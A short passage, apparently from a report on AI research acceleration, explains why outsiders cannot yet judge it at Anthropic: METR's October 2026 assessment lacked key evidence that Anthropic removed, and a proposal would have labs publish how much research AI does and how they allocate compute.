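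Outsiders cannot yet settle the question from Anthropic's data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR considered most informative because Anthropic removed it, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some of the missing inputs may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their research AI does and how they allocate their computing. If several labs published both over time, researchers could estimate the exponents from records instead of interviews.
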